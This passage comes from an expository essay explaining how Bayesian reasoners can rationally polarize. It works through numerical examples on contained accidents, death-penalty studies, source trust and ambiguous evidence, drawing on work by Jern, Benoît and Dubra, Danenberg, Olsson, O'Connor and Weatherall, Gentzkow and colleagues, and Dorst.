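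In the first family, every path from those starting variables to the evidence goes through the hypothesis. For example, smoking makes a disease more likely, and the disease shows up on a scan. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient smokes start with different credences in the disease. But if smoking affects the scan only through the disease, they must agree about what the scan shows about the disease, and Jern and colleagues prove that their credences will always move in the same direction.

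The second family contains the networks in which some path reaches the evidence without going through the hypothesis. There are three:

- The extra variable is a second cause of the evidence, like the choice of colours in the chess game.
- The extra variable causes both the hypothesis and the evidence.
- The extra variable affects how likely the hypothesis is, and also what evidence to expect if it is true. A person's general view of an institution might do both when the question is whether it has broken the rules.

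All three can make people move apart or move towards each other from opposite sides. Jern and colleagues use this to criticize the common view that convergence is sometimes rational but divergence never is. Any of their networks that allows convergence also allows divergence.

The second kind of network explains how a mixed set of results can make both sides more confident. In an example from Jern and colleagues, a patient has one of four diseases. Two belong to one class and two to another, and only the class matters for treatment. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10%. The doctors run it twice, and it names disease 1 and then disease 4.

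| | Disease 1 (first class) | Disease 2 (first class) | Disease 3 (second class) | Disease 4 (second class) | Credence in second class, before | Credence in second class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A's prior | 5% | 30% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 82% |
| Dr B's prior | 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 35% | 18% |

At least one of the results must be wrong. Dr A thinks disease 1 is rare in patients like this, so the result naming it is probably wrong, and the other result then supports the second class. Dr B reasons the same way about disease 4. Each doctor uses a prior opinion to discount a result and ends up more confident of that opinion. Bayes' rule requires this here, even though it looks circular. The discounted result is still evidence, so Dr A raises the probability of disease 1 from 5% to about 9%.

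Jern and colleagues tested whether these examples depend on carefully chosen numbers by simulating each of the three networks with random probabilities. They ran 20,000 trials with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20,000 with probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1. In each trial, they gave two simulated people different random priors. The pair moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and the kind of probabilities, so rational divergence doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. The percentages do not show how often it occurs in real disputes, because real problems and opponents are not chosen at random. Jern and colleagues conclude only that moving apart in the classic laboratory studies of polarization is not enough to show that the participants reasoned badly.

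### A contained accident

Technological risk is a natural case for this kind of analysis. When a fault occurs at a plant but the safety systems contain it and nobody is hurt, it is unclear whether people should become more or less worried about the technology.

Let H be the claim that the technology is unsafe, and V the claim that faults are a normal part of running it and its safeguards are built to absorb them. If V is true, a safe plant will have plenty of contained accidents, and an unsafe one will have fewer because some of its accidents get out of control. If V is false, a safe plant should hardly ever have a fault, and a fault of any kind is a sign of trouble. The following probabilities of a contained accident within some period are purely illustrative:

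| | V true: faults are normal and safely absorbed | V false |
|---|---|---|
| Technology unsafe | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Technology safe | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Ida and Paul accept every number in this table, and both regard H and V as independent. Ida, an optimist, has a credence of 5% that the technology is unsafe and 90% in V. Paul, a pessimist, has credences of 30% and 10%. Then they hear about a contained accident.

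For Ida, the probability of the accident is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 if the technology is unsafe and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is safe. Her likelihood ratio is 0.6, so her credence that the technology is unsafe falls from 5% to about 3%. For Paul, the two probabilities are 0.57 and 0.15. His ratio is 3.8, so his credence rises from 30% to about 62%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 59.

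What decides the direction is a person's credence in V. Anyone above 62.5% should find the accident reassuring and anyone below should find it alarming, however dangerous they thought the technology was beforehand. If engineers could settle whether V is true, Ida and Paul would read the accident in the same way:

| | Ida's credence that the technology is unsafe | Paul's credence that the technology is unsafe |
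|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 5% | 30% |
| After it, with V still uncertain | 3% | 62% |
| After it, if both know that V is true | 3% | 18% |
| After it, if both know that V is false | 24% | 72% |

Ida and Paul would also have changed their estimates if the period had passed without a contained accident, Ida going up to about 7% and Paul down to about 18%. This distinguishes them from people who find support for their opinion in everything. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green, which no Bayesian can do. To tell whether two people are polarizing rationally, an observer should therefore ask how they would have reacted to the opposite news.

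More accidents of the same kind do not bring Ida and Paul to agreement. Suppose the chance of a contained accident in each further period is as given in the first table. After a second accident in a row, Ida is at 1.9% and Paul at 76%. If 60% of periods have a contained accident in the long run, only two combinations fit the record: the technology is safe and V is true, or it is unsafe and V is false. The record can't show which is right, so identification fails, as it did with the test strips whose dyes might have been swapped. Ida ends at 0.6% and Paul at 79%, and they stay there until they get a different kind of evidence, such as news that an accident has got out of control.

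### From pairs to populations

The example assumes that the person who thinks the technology is safe also trusts its safeguards. Someone could just as easily share Ida's opinion of the risk and Paul's opinion of the safeguards. If such people were common, the accident would make many optimists more worried and many pessimists less worried, and it would not divide society as a whole.

Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that economists had mostly explained why two people might polarize, while experimenters were puzzled by whole groups doing so. They illustrate the difference with a population in which people's opinions on a claim and on the background question come from separate sources. Some people start out 67% confident in the claim and others 33%. Everyone then receives the same evidence, which supports the claim under one answer to the background question and undermines it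 under the other. Two thirds of each group become more confident in the claim. Many pairs of people therefore polarize, but the group that started at 67% responds no differently from the group that started at 33%.

For the whole population to polarize, opinions on the two questions have to be correlated. Benoît and Dubra show that earlier evidence can create this correlation without any bias. Many psychologists have supposed that people create it through bias, by adopting whatever background view protects the opinion they already hold. Benoît and Dubra's example is about whether the death penalty deters murder.

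Without the death penalty, the murder rate would rise in 10% of jurisdictions and fall in the rest. If the penalty deters murder, it turns a rise into a fall in one case out of ten. The background question is why jurisdictions adopt it. If they adopt it because murders are increasing, the rate would have risen in 80% of them without the penalty. If they adopt it for unrelated political reasons, the rate would have risen in only 10%. Dora and Emil both start out 50% confident that the penalty deters murder, but Dora gives a 17.1% probability that jurisdictions adopt it because murders are increasing, and Emil only 1.3%.

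In a study of two jurisdictions that adopted the penalty, murders rose in one and fell in the other. On the first explanation, murders were expected to rise in both places, so the fall is a sign of deterrence. On the second, they were expected to fall in both, so the rise suggests that the penalty did nothing. Dora's credence in deterrence goes to 50.1% and Emil's to 47.9%. As a result of the study, the person with more confidence in deterrence, Dora, is now also the one readier to see a mixed result as support for it. After a second study with the same result, Dora's credence rises to 53.0% and Emil's falls to 46.2%. In a population of such people, everyone above 48.5% goes up and everyone below goes down.

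Ida and Paul's disagreement could have arisen in the same way. If both had initially put the risk at 15%, with their different opinions about safeguards, one contained accident would have lowered her estimate to about 10% and raised his to about 40%.

Benoît and Dubra state the conditions in terms of four likelihoods. Let p and q be the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, given one answer to the background question. Let r and t be the same two probabilities given the other answer. The evidence is *equivocal* if p > q and r < t, or the reverse, so it supports the claim on one answer and counts against it on the other. The contained accident is equivocal. Two pieces of evidence are *similar* if p/q is greater than r/t for both, or smaller for both. Suppose everyone in a population has seen the same earlier evidence. Then there is a level of confidence in the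 claim above which everyone becomes more confident and below which everyone becomes less confident if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the old.

The result applies especially to experts, who share a body of evidence and can still disagree about how to interpret it. In a typical business cycle, wages change little while employment changes a lot. Neo-Keynesian economists see this as a sign that markets work badly because prices are slow to adjust. Their "freshwater" opponents think markets work well, and that people's willingness to work responds strongly to small changes in pay. Another ordinary business cycle will tend to make both groups more confident in their own views.

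This explanation also predicts, as a simple theory of bias would not, that unfamiliar kinds of evidence should not divide people along existing lines, even if they disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Suppose that supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence have formed their opinions from stories of near misses. They then hear that experiments show people to be good judges of risk, which favours deterrence, and that brain research shows people reacting emotionally to extreme threats, which does not. How much weight someone gives to brain research has little to do with their opinion of backup systems, so about as many supporters as opponents should become more confident in deterrence.

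Two people can polarize on evidence that is not equivocal. Suppose the second study of the death penalty had found that murders rose in both places. On either explanation, this counts against deterrence. But it also strongly suggests that jurisdictions adopt the penalty when murders are increasing, and if they do, Dora's earlier evidence favours deterrence. The two effects nearly cancel, and her confidence in deterrence rises from 50.1% to 50.2% while Emil's falls slightly. Benoît and Dubra call evidence *unbalanced* if it is more likely on one answer to the background question than on the other, whether or not the claim is true. They prove that a piece of evidence can polarize some pair of people if and only if it is equivocal or unbalanced. However, unbalanced evidence cannot divide a population in the same way, because people who are already sure of the background answer have nothing to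 learn about it. In the example, people who start below 47% and people who start above 51% both become less confident in deterrence.

Everyone in this model starts from the same prior, and their opinions about the background question differ because they have different private information. If they pooled that information they would agree, so their disagreement is not persistent in the strict sense. Even without pooling it they would eventually converge, because enough data on murder rates would settle both questions. But at every stage, another mixed study would still push the people with the strongest opinions in opposite directions. An observer who saw only these reactions might conclude that the population's opinions were diverging, even though they were slowly converging.

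Benoît and Dubra also conclude from the model that people who want to reduce a disagreement should often give the parties information about the background question rather than more evidence about the question in dispute. Ida and Paul would gain more from an engineering study of how faults spread than from news of another contained accident.

### Polarizing on every issue at once

In all these cases, the people polarize on one question because they are unsure about another, but they need not polarize on the second. After the contained accident, for instance, Ida's credence that the safeguards absorb faults rises from 90% to 98%, and Paul's also rises, from 10% to 18%. Political opponents, however, often seem to move apart on every question at once. Danenberg (2026) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that Bayesians can do this too.

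Danenberg's example is about economic policy and immigration, but the same numbers work for two plainly factual questions. Greta and Hugo want to know whether each of two pesticides is harmful. Greta leans towards thinking each is harmless, and Hugo leans towards thinking each is harmful. They then learn that both pesticides act on the body through the same mechanism, so either both are harmful or neither is. This news is equally probable in either case, so it does not indicate which is true.

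| | Neither harmful | Only the first | Only the second | Both harmful | Credence that the first is harmful (same for the second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta, before | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Greta, after | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Hugo, before | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Hugo, after | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

When Greta and Hugo learn that the pesticides are either both harmless or both harmful, Greta's credence that each is harmless rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while Hugo's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Both already leaned slightly the same way on the two pesticides, Greta towards harmless and Hugo towards harmful, and the new evidence makes each person's two opinions support each other. If they had learned instead that exactly one pesticide is harmful, both would have ended at 1/2 for each pesticide and so agreed.

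The divergence is permanent because the news leaves two possibilities that no further evidence of the same kind can separate. Danenberg works out which evidence can have this lasting effect when there are two issues, each with any finite number of possible answers. The evidence must leave the extreme answers open on each issue while ruling out some combinations that contain them. It must not clearly favour one side or tie high answers on one issue to low answers on the other. If each issue has only two possible answers, the only evidence that qualifies is the discovery that the issues go together, but with more answers other kinds qualify too, including some that make the issues less closely aligned.

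People can expect only a limited amount of this polarization. Greta and Hugo each thought there was a 50% chance that the pesticides had the same effect, and the gap between their credences about each pesticide grew from 25 points to 50. If they had each put that chance at 90% and ended with the same credences as in the original case, polarization would have been much more likely but would have added only 5 points to the gap.

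Danenberg also proves that Bayesians cannot polarize on everything. Greta and Hugo have moved apart on each pesticide, but both have *raised* their credence that neither is harmful, and both have raised their credence that both are. In the long run, everyone's credence goes up for each combination that still fits the evidence and drops to zero for the rest, so two people always move in the same direction on any particular combination. Danenberg compares three standards of polarization, each stricter than the last:

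| People move apart on | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| each issue separately | Possible | Possible |
| these, and every claim that several issues are all above given levels, such as "both are harmful" | Possible | Impossible |
| these, and every other claim that a higher answer on some issue could make true but never false, such as "at least one is harmful" | Impossible | Impossible |

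The middle row needs evidence that is more likely in one extreme case than in the other. Suppose Greta now gives 90% to neither pesticide being harmful and 2% to both, Hugo gives 2% to neither and 90% to both, and they each give 4% to each of the two mixed cases. They see a result that is certain if neither is harmful, has a 50% chance if both are, and is impossible if only one is. Greta's credence that both are harmful drops from 2% to 1%, and Hugo's rises from 90% to 96%. But they both become less confident that at least one is harmful, with Greta going from 10% to 1% and Hugo from 98% to 96%. A result like this also points towards the truth, so they would come to agree if they kept seeing such results.

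Surveys usually ask about one issue at a time, and Bayesians can remain polarized on a single issue. A survey that also asked about combinations of issues could provide evidence of another explanation. If two groups moved steadily apart both on whether neither pesticide is harmful and on whether both are, shared evidence and Bayes' rule could not explain this.

Danenberg suggests that the growing alignment of political issues in the United States may have helped cause polarization there. People might learn, for example, that left-wing economics and strict social traditionalism are hard to hold together. The model shows that alignment could have this effect, but doesn't explain where the alignment came from. Opinions about the best policy also depend partly on what people want, so survey data on policies cannot show how much of the change in opinion comes from changes in credence.

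### How factions form

Greta and Hugo end up with matching opinions on two questions. In *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (2024), the philosopher David Freeborn studies the same effect in larger groups. He uses "factionalization" to mean that beliefs across a population diverge and become correlated as they do, so knowing someone's opinion on one subject helps to predict their opinion on another.

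In the main example, people wonder whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer works. They agree that a low reading is 90% likely if the pressure is low and the barometer works, or if the pressure is not low and the barometer systematically gives wrong readings. In the other two cases, they agree that it is 10% likely. If someone starts out 70% confident that the pressure is low and 60% confident that the barometer works, a low reading raises these credences to 76% and 74%. If someone else starts at 30% and 40%, the same reading lowers their credences to 24% and 26%.

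Freeborn simulated 40 people whose opinions on the two questions were initially spread out and unrelated. After 20 pieces of weak evidence about what the barometer indicated, they had gathered into two clusters. One believed that the pressure was low and the barometer worked, and the other believed neither. When Freeborn made the barometer's reliability depend on its type and on whether that type could be trusted, a population of 60 split into four groups. In a simpler network, where people considered only air pressure and rain and agreed on how the two were related, everyone moved in the same direction and their opinions came closer together.

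The simulated people differ only in their initial credences. None of them copies anyone else or belongs to a party, and the evidence they share is not enough to settle every question. Freeborn suggests that trust in scientific institutions could play the barometer's role in real life, linking opinions about vaccines to opinions about climate change, though social ties and political alliances probably contribute too.

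Freeborn argues that if such people's opinions spread out overall, they should expect factions to form rather than opinions to scatter in every direction. The argument concerns people's joint distributions, which are their credences in every combination of answers, not just in each answer separately. When two people share all the conditional probabilities and receive the same information, each should expect their joint distributions to become more alike, even if their opinions on the individual questions move apart. An unlikely piece of evidence could still drive the joint distributions further apart, because the result is only about what people should expect.

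## Trust in sources

In Freeborn's weather example, a person who sees a low barometer reading learns something about both the air pressure and the barometer. People who hear a report are in much the same position. They rarely know exactly how reliable the speaker is, so a Bayesian has to use the report to judge both the claim and the speaker.

### Learning about a claim and its source together

Suppose an inspector whom nobody knows examines a footbridge and reports that it is dangerous. Before the report, Rosa thought there was a 20% chance that the bridge was dangerous, and Jonas thought there was a 90% chance. Both thought there was a 50% chance that the inspector was reliable and would report the truth, and a 50% chance that he would guess, in which case he was equally likely to say "dangerous" or "safe" whatever the state of the bridge.

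The report rules out the possibility that the bridge is safe and the inspector reliable. It also halves the weight of the two possibilities in which he is guessing, because a guesser would have said "safe" half the time. Scaling the results back up to 100% gives:

| | Rosa, before | Rosa, after | Jonas, before | Jonas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, inspector reliable | 10% | 29% | 45% | 64% |
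| Dangerous, inspector guessing | 10% | 14% | 45% | 32% |
| Safe, inspector reliable | 40% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Safe, inspector guessing | 40% | 57% | 5% | 4% |

Rosa's credence in danger rises from 20% to 43%, and Jonas's from 90% to 96%. But Rosa's trust in the inspector, meaning her credence that the inspector is reliable, falls from 50% to 29%, while Jonas's rises from 50% to 64%.

If t is a person's trust in the inspector, the likelihood ratio for danger is (1 + t)/(1 − t). This is 3 for both Rosa and Jonas, so both become more confident that the bridge is dangerous. The likelihood ratio for the inspector's reliability is h/0.5, where h is the person's earlier credence in danger. It is 0.4 for Rosa and 1.8 for Jonas. The report therefore raises the trust of anyone who already thought danger more likely than not, and lowers the trust of anyone who thought it less likely than not.

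Every step here is Bayesian. Rosa trusts the inspector less after his bad news, but she also believes the news more than she did before, so she isn't punishing him for it. She doubts him for the same reason that the economist doubted an unexpected study of peer effects.

The change in trust affects how much they believe the inspector's next report. Suppose he says that a garden wall in another town is dangerous, and both had a credence of 50% that it was. Rosa's credence rises to 64% and Jonas's to 82%. They started with the same credence and heard the same report, but they now disagree about the wall because their earlier disagreement about a bridge led them to trust the inspector to different degrees.

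### Conflicting reports

A single report from someone who at worst guesses cannot make people polarize on the claim itself, because it moves everyone towards what the speaker said. But two conflicting reports can make people polarize. Henderson and Alexander Gebharter found that this can happen even if people start with the same credence in the claim and differ only in how reliable they think the sources are.

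In the murder trial, a police report points to guilt and a DNA report points to innocence. Two jurors start out 50% confident of guilt, and both assume that each source is either reliable or guessing. One has 80% trust in the police and 40% in the laboratory. The police report multiplies this juror's odds on guilt by 9 and the DNA report divides them by 2.3, so the juror ends up 79% confident of guilt. The other juror has 40% trust in the police and 80% in the laboratory, and ends up at 21%. A juror who trusted both sources equally would stay at 50%, however high or low that trust was.

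This too is strictly Bayesian. As in Benoît and Dubra's model, earlier evidence can lead people to polarize later. Suppose a second inspector, new to both Rosa and Jonas, says that the garden wall is safe, and they give him the usual 50% trust. His report divides their odds by 3, so Rosa ends at 38% and Jonas at 61%. They began with the same trust in both inspectors and the same opinion of the wall, but their opinions have moved in opposite directions.

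### Sources suspected of misleading

A single report can polarize people if some of them expect the speaker to mislead. Suppose the bridge inspector might also be a liar who always reports the opposite of the truth. Rosa thinks there is a 20% chance that he is truthful, 50% that he is a liar and 30% that he is guessing. Jonas thinks there is a 50% chance that he is truthful, 20% that he is a liar and 30% that he is guessing. Rosa's likelihood ratio for danger is then 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and Jonas's is 1.86. When the inspector reports danger, Rosa's credence falls from 20% to 12% and Jonas's rises from 90% to 94%. Their views of the inspector are the kind of background variable that allowed polarization in the chess example.

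The philosopher Erik Olsson has studied this mechanism in Laputa, a computer model of people who exchange reports about a yes-or-no question. Trust in Laputa is a person's estimate of how often a source tells the truth, so 0.5 means the source is no better than a coin toss and anything lower means it tends to mislead. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), Olsson simulated groups whose members mostly trusted one another and leaned very slightly towards a claim. After ten rounds, almost everyone was certain of it. Groups split when people either trusted colleagues who made false reports or distrusted colleagues who told the truth.

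*Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) illustrates the effect with two people, Mary and John. Mary has 75% credence in a claim and a trust of 0.54 in a source, while John has 25% credence and a trust of 0.46. When the source asserts the claim, both update by Bayes' rule. Mary's odds rise by a factor of 0.54/0.46 and John's fall by the same factor, which moves their credences to 78% and 22%.

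Olsson also gives both of them a trust of exactly 0.5. Their opinions of the claim don't change after the first report, but they move apart when the source repeats it. This second split depends on a shortcut in the model, which treats trust in the source as unconnected with whether the claim is true. The first report slightly raises Mary's trust because she expected the claim to be true, and lowers John's because he expected it to be false. The model then uses these new levels of trust to weigh the repeated report. But Mary's trust rose only because she thinks the claim is probably true. If it is false, the first report is a sign that the source misleads, and a misleading source would be just as likely to repeat a false claim as a reliable source would be to repeat a true one. A Bayesian who kept track of this connection would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not move, however many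 times the source repeated the claim. In effect, the shortcut counts Mary's initial opinion twice, first in judging the source and then in judging the claim.

When trust is unequal from the start, the split can occur without the shortcut. With the trust distributions that Olsson uses, twenty such reports would move Mary and John to about 96% and 4% even if both were fully consistent.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel ran the Laputa model with 285 different kinds of group. All of them polarized to some degree, most of them completely. This happened even when the researchers held trust fixed or stopped people from repeating a message without making new inquiries. Pallavicini and colleagues blamed the fact that people in the model don't treat disagreement as evidence about their own abilities. They thought a person who disagrees with an equally careful colleague should also lose some confidence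 in their own inquiries. Olsson replied that groups in Laputa polarize even when nobody makes any inquiries, so lower confidence in them would not prevent this.

Olsson's reply rules out that explanation, but the figures are still weak evidence of how often ideal Bayesians would polarize, because holding trust fixed replaces one shortcut with another. A hundred identical reports then count as a hundred separate confirmations, which would be right only for someone who already knew exactly how reliable the source was.

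### Judging the source first

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng treat a shortcut they call pre-screening as a common human mistake. A person uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then uses that judgment to decide how much weight to give the same statements.

If Rosa pre-screened the bridge inspector, she would first lower her trust in him to 29%, then weigh his report with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 3, and end at 31% instead of 43%. If Jonas did the same, he would raise his trust to 64% and end at 98% instead of 96%. The gap between them would be 67 percentage points, compared with 54 if they had followed Bayes' rule.

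Pre-screening can divide people who agree about everything at the start. Suppose two people are 50% confident that a bridge is dangerous and have 50% trust in each of two inspectors. One inspector says the bridge is dangerous and the other says it is safe. A Bayesian would stay at 50% whichever report came first. Someone who pre-screens each report and hears "dangerous" first becomes 75% confident that the bridge is dangerous. The second report contradicts what they now think is likely, so their trust in that inspector falls to 33% and his report lowers their confidence only to 60%. Someone who pre-screens and hears "safe" first ends at 40%. The two people now disagree about whether the bridge is probably dangerous, although they have the same priors, evidence and values and made the same mistake.

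In another version of the paper, Hsiaw and Cheng predict that first impressions of an expert's credibility will cause lasting disagreement, and that too little trust will be hard to undo.

### Trusting those who agree

A still simpler habit is to trust people more the closer their opinions are to one's own. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) suggests that doctors may have done this in the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. They disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Both sides seem to want to relieve their patients' suffering, and both read the same articles. But many on one side regard the other side as quacks, and the other side suspects its critics of serving industry.

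In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, between 2 and 20 scientists compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. Scientists who think so keep testing it, and everyone sees all the results. They apply Bayes' rule to their own results, but are unsure whether to believe other people's. For these they use a rule proposed by Jeffrey, the philosopher who imagined the skater on the frozen lake:

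new credence in H = c × P(H | E) + (1 − c) × P(H | not-E)

Here c is the scientist's credence that the reported result E really occurred. It depends on the distance d between the two scientists' credences in H and on a number m that sets how quickly trust falls with distance:

c = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

If two scientists agree completely, c is 1 and the rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditionalizing. Once m × d reaches 1, c falls to P(E), the probability the scientist would have assigned to the result without the report, so the report has no effect.

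For example, suppose one scientist is 60% confident in the new treatment and another is 30% confident. The first tries it ten times, succeeds seven times and becomes 88% confident. If the second scientist took this result at face value, their confidence would rise to 68%, but they discount it because the first scientist's beliefs are so far from their own, and their confidence rises only to 45%. The gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will discount the next result more heavily.

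When the simulated scientists did not discount one another's results, they always reached a consensus. With the discounting parameter m set to 1, they still always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in permanent division, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one, though these percentages depend heavily on the settings. In another version, scientists treated results from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the doubters' credences fell below 1%.

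Jeffrey's rule is a recognized extension of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. The formula for c is a shortcut, which O'Connor and Weatherall call a heuristic and do not claim is rational. They point out that some set of opinions about colleagues' honesty would always lead a Bayesian to the same values of c. Those opinions would be badly wrong here, since every scientist in the model reports honestly. Under this formula, a distrusted colleague also cannot regain trust by producing more data. Still, people often have good reason to ignore sources with bizarre opinions, and O'Connor and Weatherall note that in the 1950s tobacco companies set up a research committee that spread misleading results.

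*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people with opinions on several topics, who judge one another by how much they agree overall. A dispute about one topic can then make them ignore each other's evidence about the rest. As Freeborn observes, their opinions become correlated even though the topics are unrelated, so the correlation comes entirely from trust.

### Certainty about one's own impartiality

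Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, consider someone who follows the news on a long series of questions, such as how well masks prevent disease or how much fraud there was in an election. This person never finds out the true answers, but has a rough judgement of their own about each question and learns to trust sources whose reports tend to match it. They know their judgement is unreliable but are certain that it doesn't lean to the left or the right. In fact, it leans slightly. In the long run, if they know how accurate their judgement is,

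trust in a source = α + (b × β)/a

The source's accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and the right-wing position, leaving aside any connection between that position and the truth. The person's accuracy and bias are a and b.

Suppose a reader's judgements have an accuracy of only 0.2 and a rightward bias of 0.1. A neutral newspaper has an accuracy of 0.7. Two partisan newspapers each have an accuracy of 0.5, one with a bias of 0.5 to the right and the other with a bias of 0.5 to the left. The reader's trust is 0.70 in the neutral paper, 0.75 in the right-wing one and 0.25 in the left-wing one. A reader with the opposite bias has the same trust in the neutral paper, but the figures for the two partisan papers are swapped. Each reader therefore trusts the partisan paper on their own side more than the neutral one,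 which is more accurate.

The bias has such a large effect because the readers' own judgements are poor. Even a perfect newspaper would have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. The first reader's judgement has a correlation of 0.15 with the right-wing paper and 0.14 with the neutral one, and the reader takes this tiny difference as a sign that the right-wing paper is more accurate.

Following more sources may not reduce disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues compare people who follow one source with people who follow three: a neutral one and two that lean in opposite directions. When people's own bias is small enough, those who follow one source all choose the neutral one, while those who follow all three combine them into a mixture that leans their own way, and so disagree more. With a somewhat larger bias, following all three reduces disagreement.

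People in this model learn by Bayesian updating throughout. Their mistake is to start by giving zero probability to being biased, though Gentzkow and colleagues get similar results when people allow for a very small bias. The bias may come from motivated reasoning, in which case values can contribute to the disagreement. It may also come from experience, as when a person who went to good public schools finds it easier to think of the benefits of teachers' unions than of their costs. Even if motivated reasoning did create the original bias, that bias could be slight, and most of the eventual disagreement would come from what people learned about whom to trust.

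### Checking a source's record

Rosa and Jonas could check the bridge inspector's past work. Suppose engineers take apart five other structures he has reported on, and Rosa and Jonas both accept the engineers' findings. A reliable inspector would have been right every time and a guesser half the time, so each correct report doubles the odds that he is reliable.

| | Rosa's credence in danger | Rosa's trust | Jonas's credence in danger | Jonas's trust |
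|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before his report | 20% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| After his report | 43% | 29% | 96% | 64% |
| After five correct results | 94% | 93% | 99.8% | 98% |
| If the first result is wrong | 20% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Five correct results bring them close to agreement about the bridge, though nobody has examined it again. A single wrong result also makes them agree about the inspector, but they still disagree about the bridge as much as they did at the start, because they now know that his report was worthless. If they had thought he might be a consistent liar, a long enough record of false reports would have been as useful as a record of true ones, since both would have concluded that the bridge was safe.

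Checks can do this only if both sides trust whoever carries them out. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, people who have no standard they trust can never find out whether a source is accurate, worthless or systematically wrong. If everyone accepted the same unbiased standard, they would all come to trust each source to the same degree. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore suggest giving more prominence to sources that people on both sides already trust.

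O'Connor and Weatherall similarly propose that a neutral group should review the evidence on Lyme disease. Under their own rule, this would be difficult if opinions were already far apart. Suppose m is 2, one side is at 99% and the other is at 5%. Each side would ignore anyone more than 50 points away, so the reviewers' own credence would have to be between 49% and 55% for both sides to listen. They could then lose one side if the evidence changed their minds. A proven record would help only if people judged the reviewers by it rather than by their conclusions.

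People also have to agree about how much a source's past accuracy shows about its other claims. An inspector may be good at judging walls and bad at judging bridges, and one who wanted to mislead people about a single bridge would have reason to be accurate about everything else. Rosa and Jonas might accept all five results and still disagree about how much those results show about the sixth. If the inspector specialised in a kind of failure that had never happened, Rosa and Jonas might have no relevant results to check.

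## Evidence whose bearing is unclear

Rosa and Jonas were unsure about the bridge and the inspector, but each could work out exactly what to conclude from the inspector's report. People often can't do that with real evidence. Someone who has read a long study may not know whether it should change her mind, or by how much.

Researchers who think that evidence with an unclear bearing helps to explain polarization often call it "ambiguous", but they don't all mean the same thing. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, calls evidence ambiguous if a rational person should be unsure what the rational response to it is. The economists Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call a signal ambiguous if people can read it in more than one way, as with a remark that might be a joke or an insult. Decision theorists use the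 word for gambles with unknown probabilities, such as a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents nobody knows.

### Reflection

Suppose someone is about to receive evidence and wonders what she will rationally think afterwards. She can list her possible later credences and average them, weighting each by its probability. For a standard Bayesian, this average always equals her present credence:

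credence in q now = expected value of later rational credence in q

Philosophers call this rule reflection. Ida, the optimist about the contained accident, obeys it. She thought there was a 54% chance of such an accident, which would lower her credence that the technology was unsafe from 5% to 3.1%, and a 46% chance of a period without one, which would raise it to 7.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the 5% she started with.

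A standard Bayesian can therefore expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. If she expected better-informed reasoning to make her more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. Ida and Paul's disagreement grew after the accident, but they couldn't have predicted this, because a period without an accident would have reduced it.

Dorst thinks that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction if he went to Oxford. His choice of university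 was not evidence for or against the distinction. If people in this position are rational, then rationality cannot require reflection, the principle that your current opinion should match the opinion you expect to have later.

### The word search

In Dorst's main example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps, such as F R _ _ L. If the coin landed heads, some English word fits the string, as "frail" and "frill" fit this one. If it landed tails, none does. She has seven seconds to look for a word. Suppose she finds a word for half of the strings that have one.

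| What happens | Chance | Standard credence in a word | Credence with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard analysis, when Haley fails to find a word, she learns only that she has failed. There is a word in one third of these cases, so her credence that there is one should drop to 1/3. Her average credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as reflection requires.

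Failing to find a word feels less clear-cut. Haley may suspect she has missed something obvious, and so be reluctant to go as low as 1/3. If failure left her at 45%, her average confidence would be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45, or about 59%. But someone who knew that there was a word in only a third of the failed cases would be making a mistake if they went to 45% after every failure.

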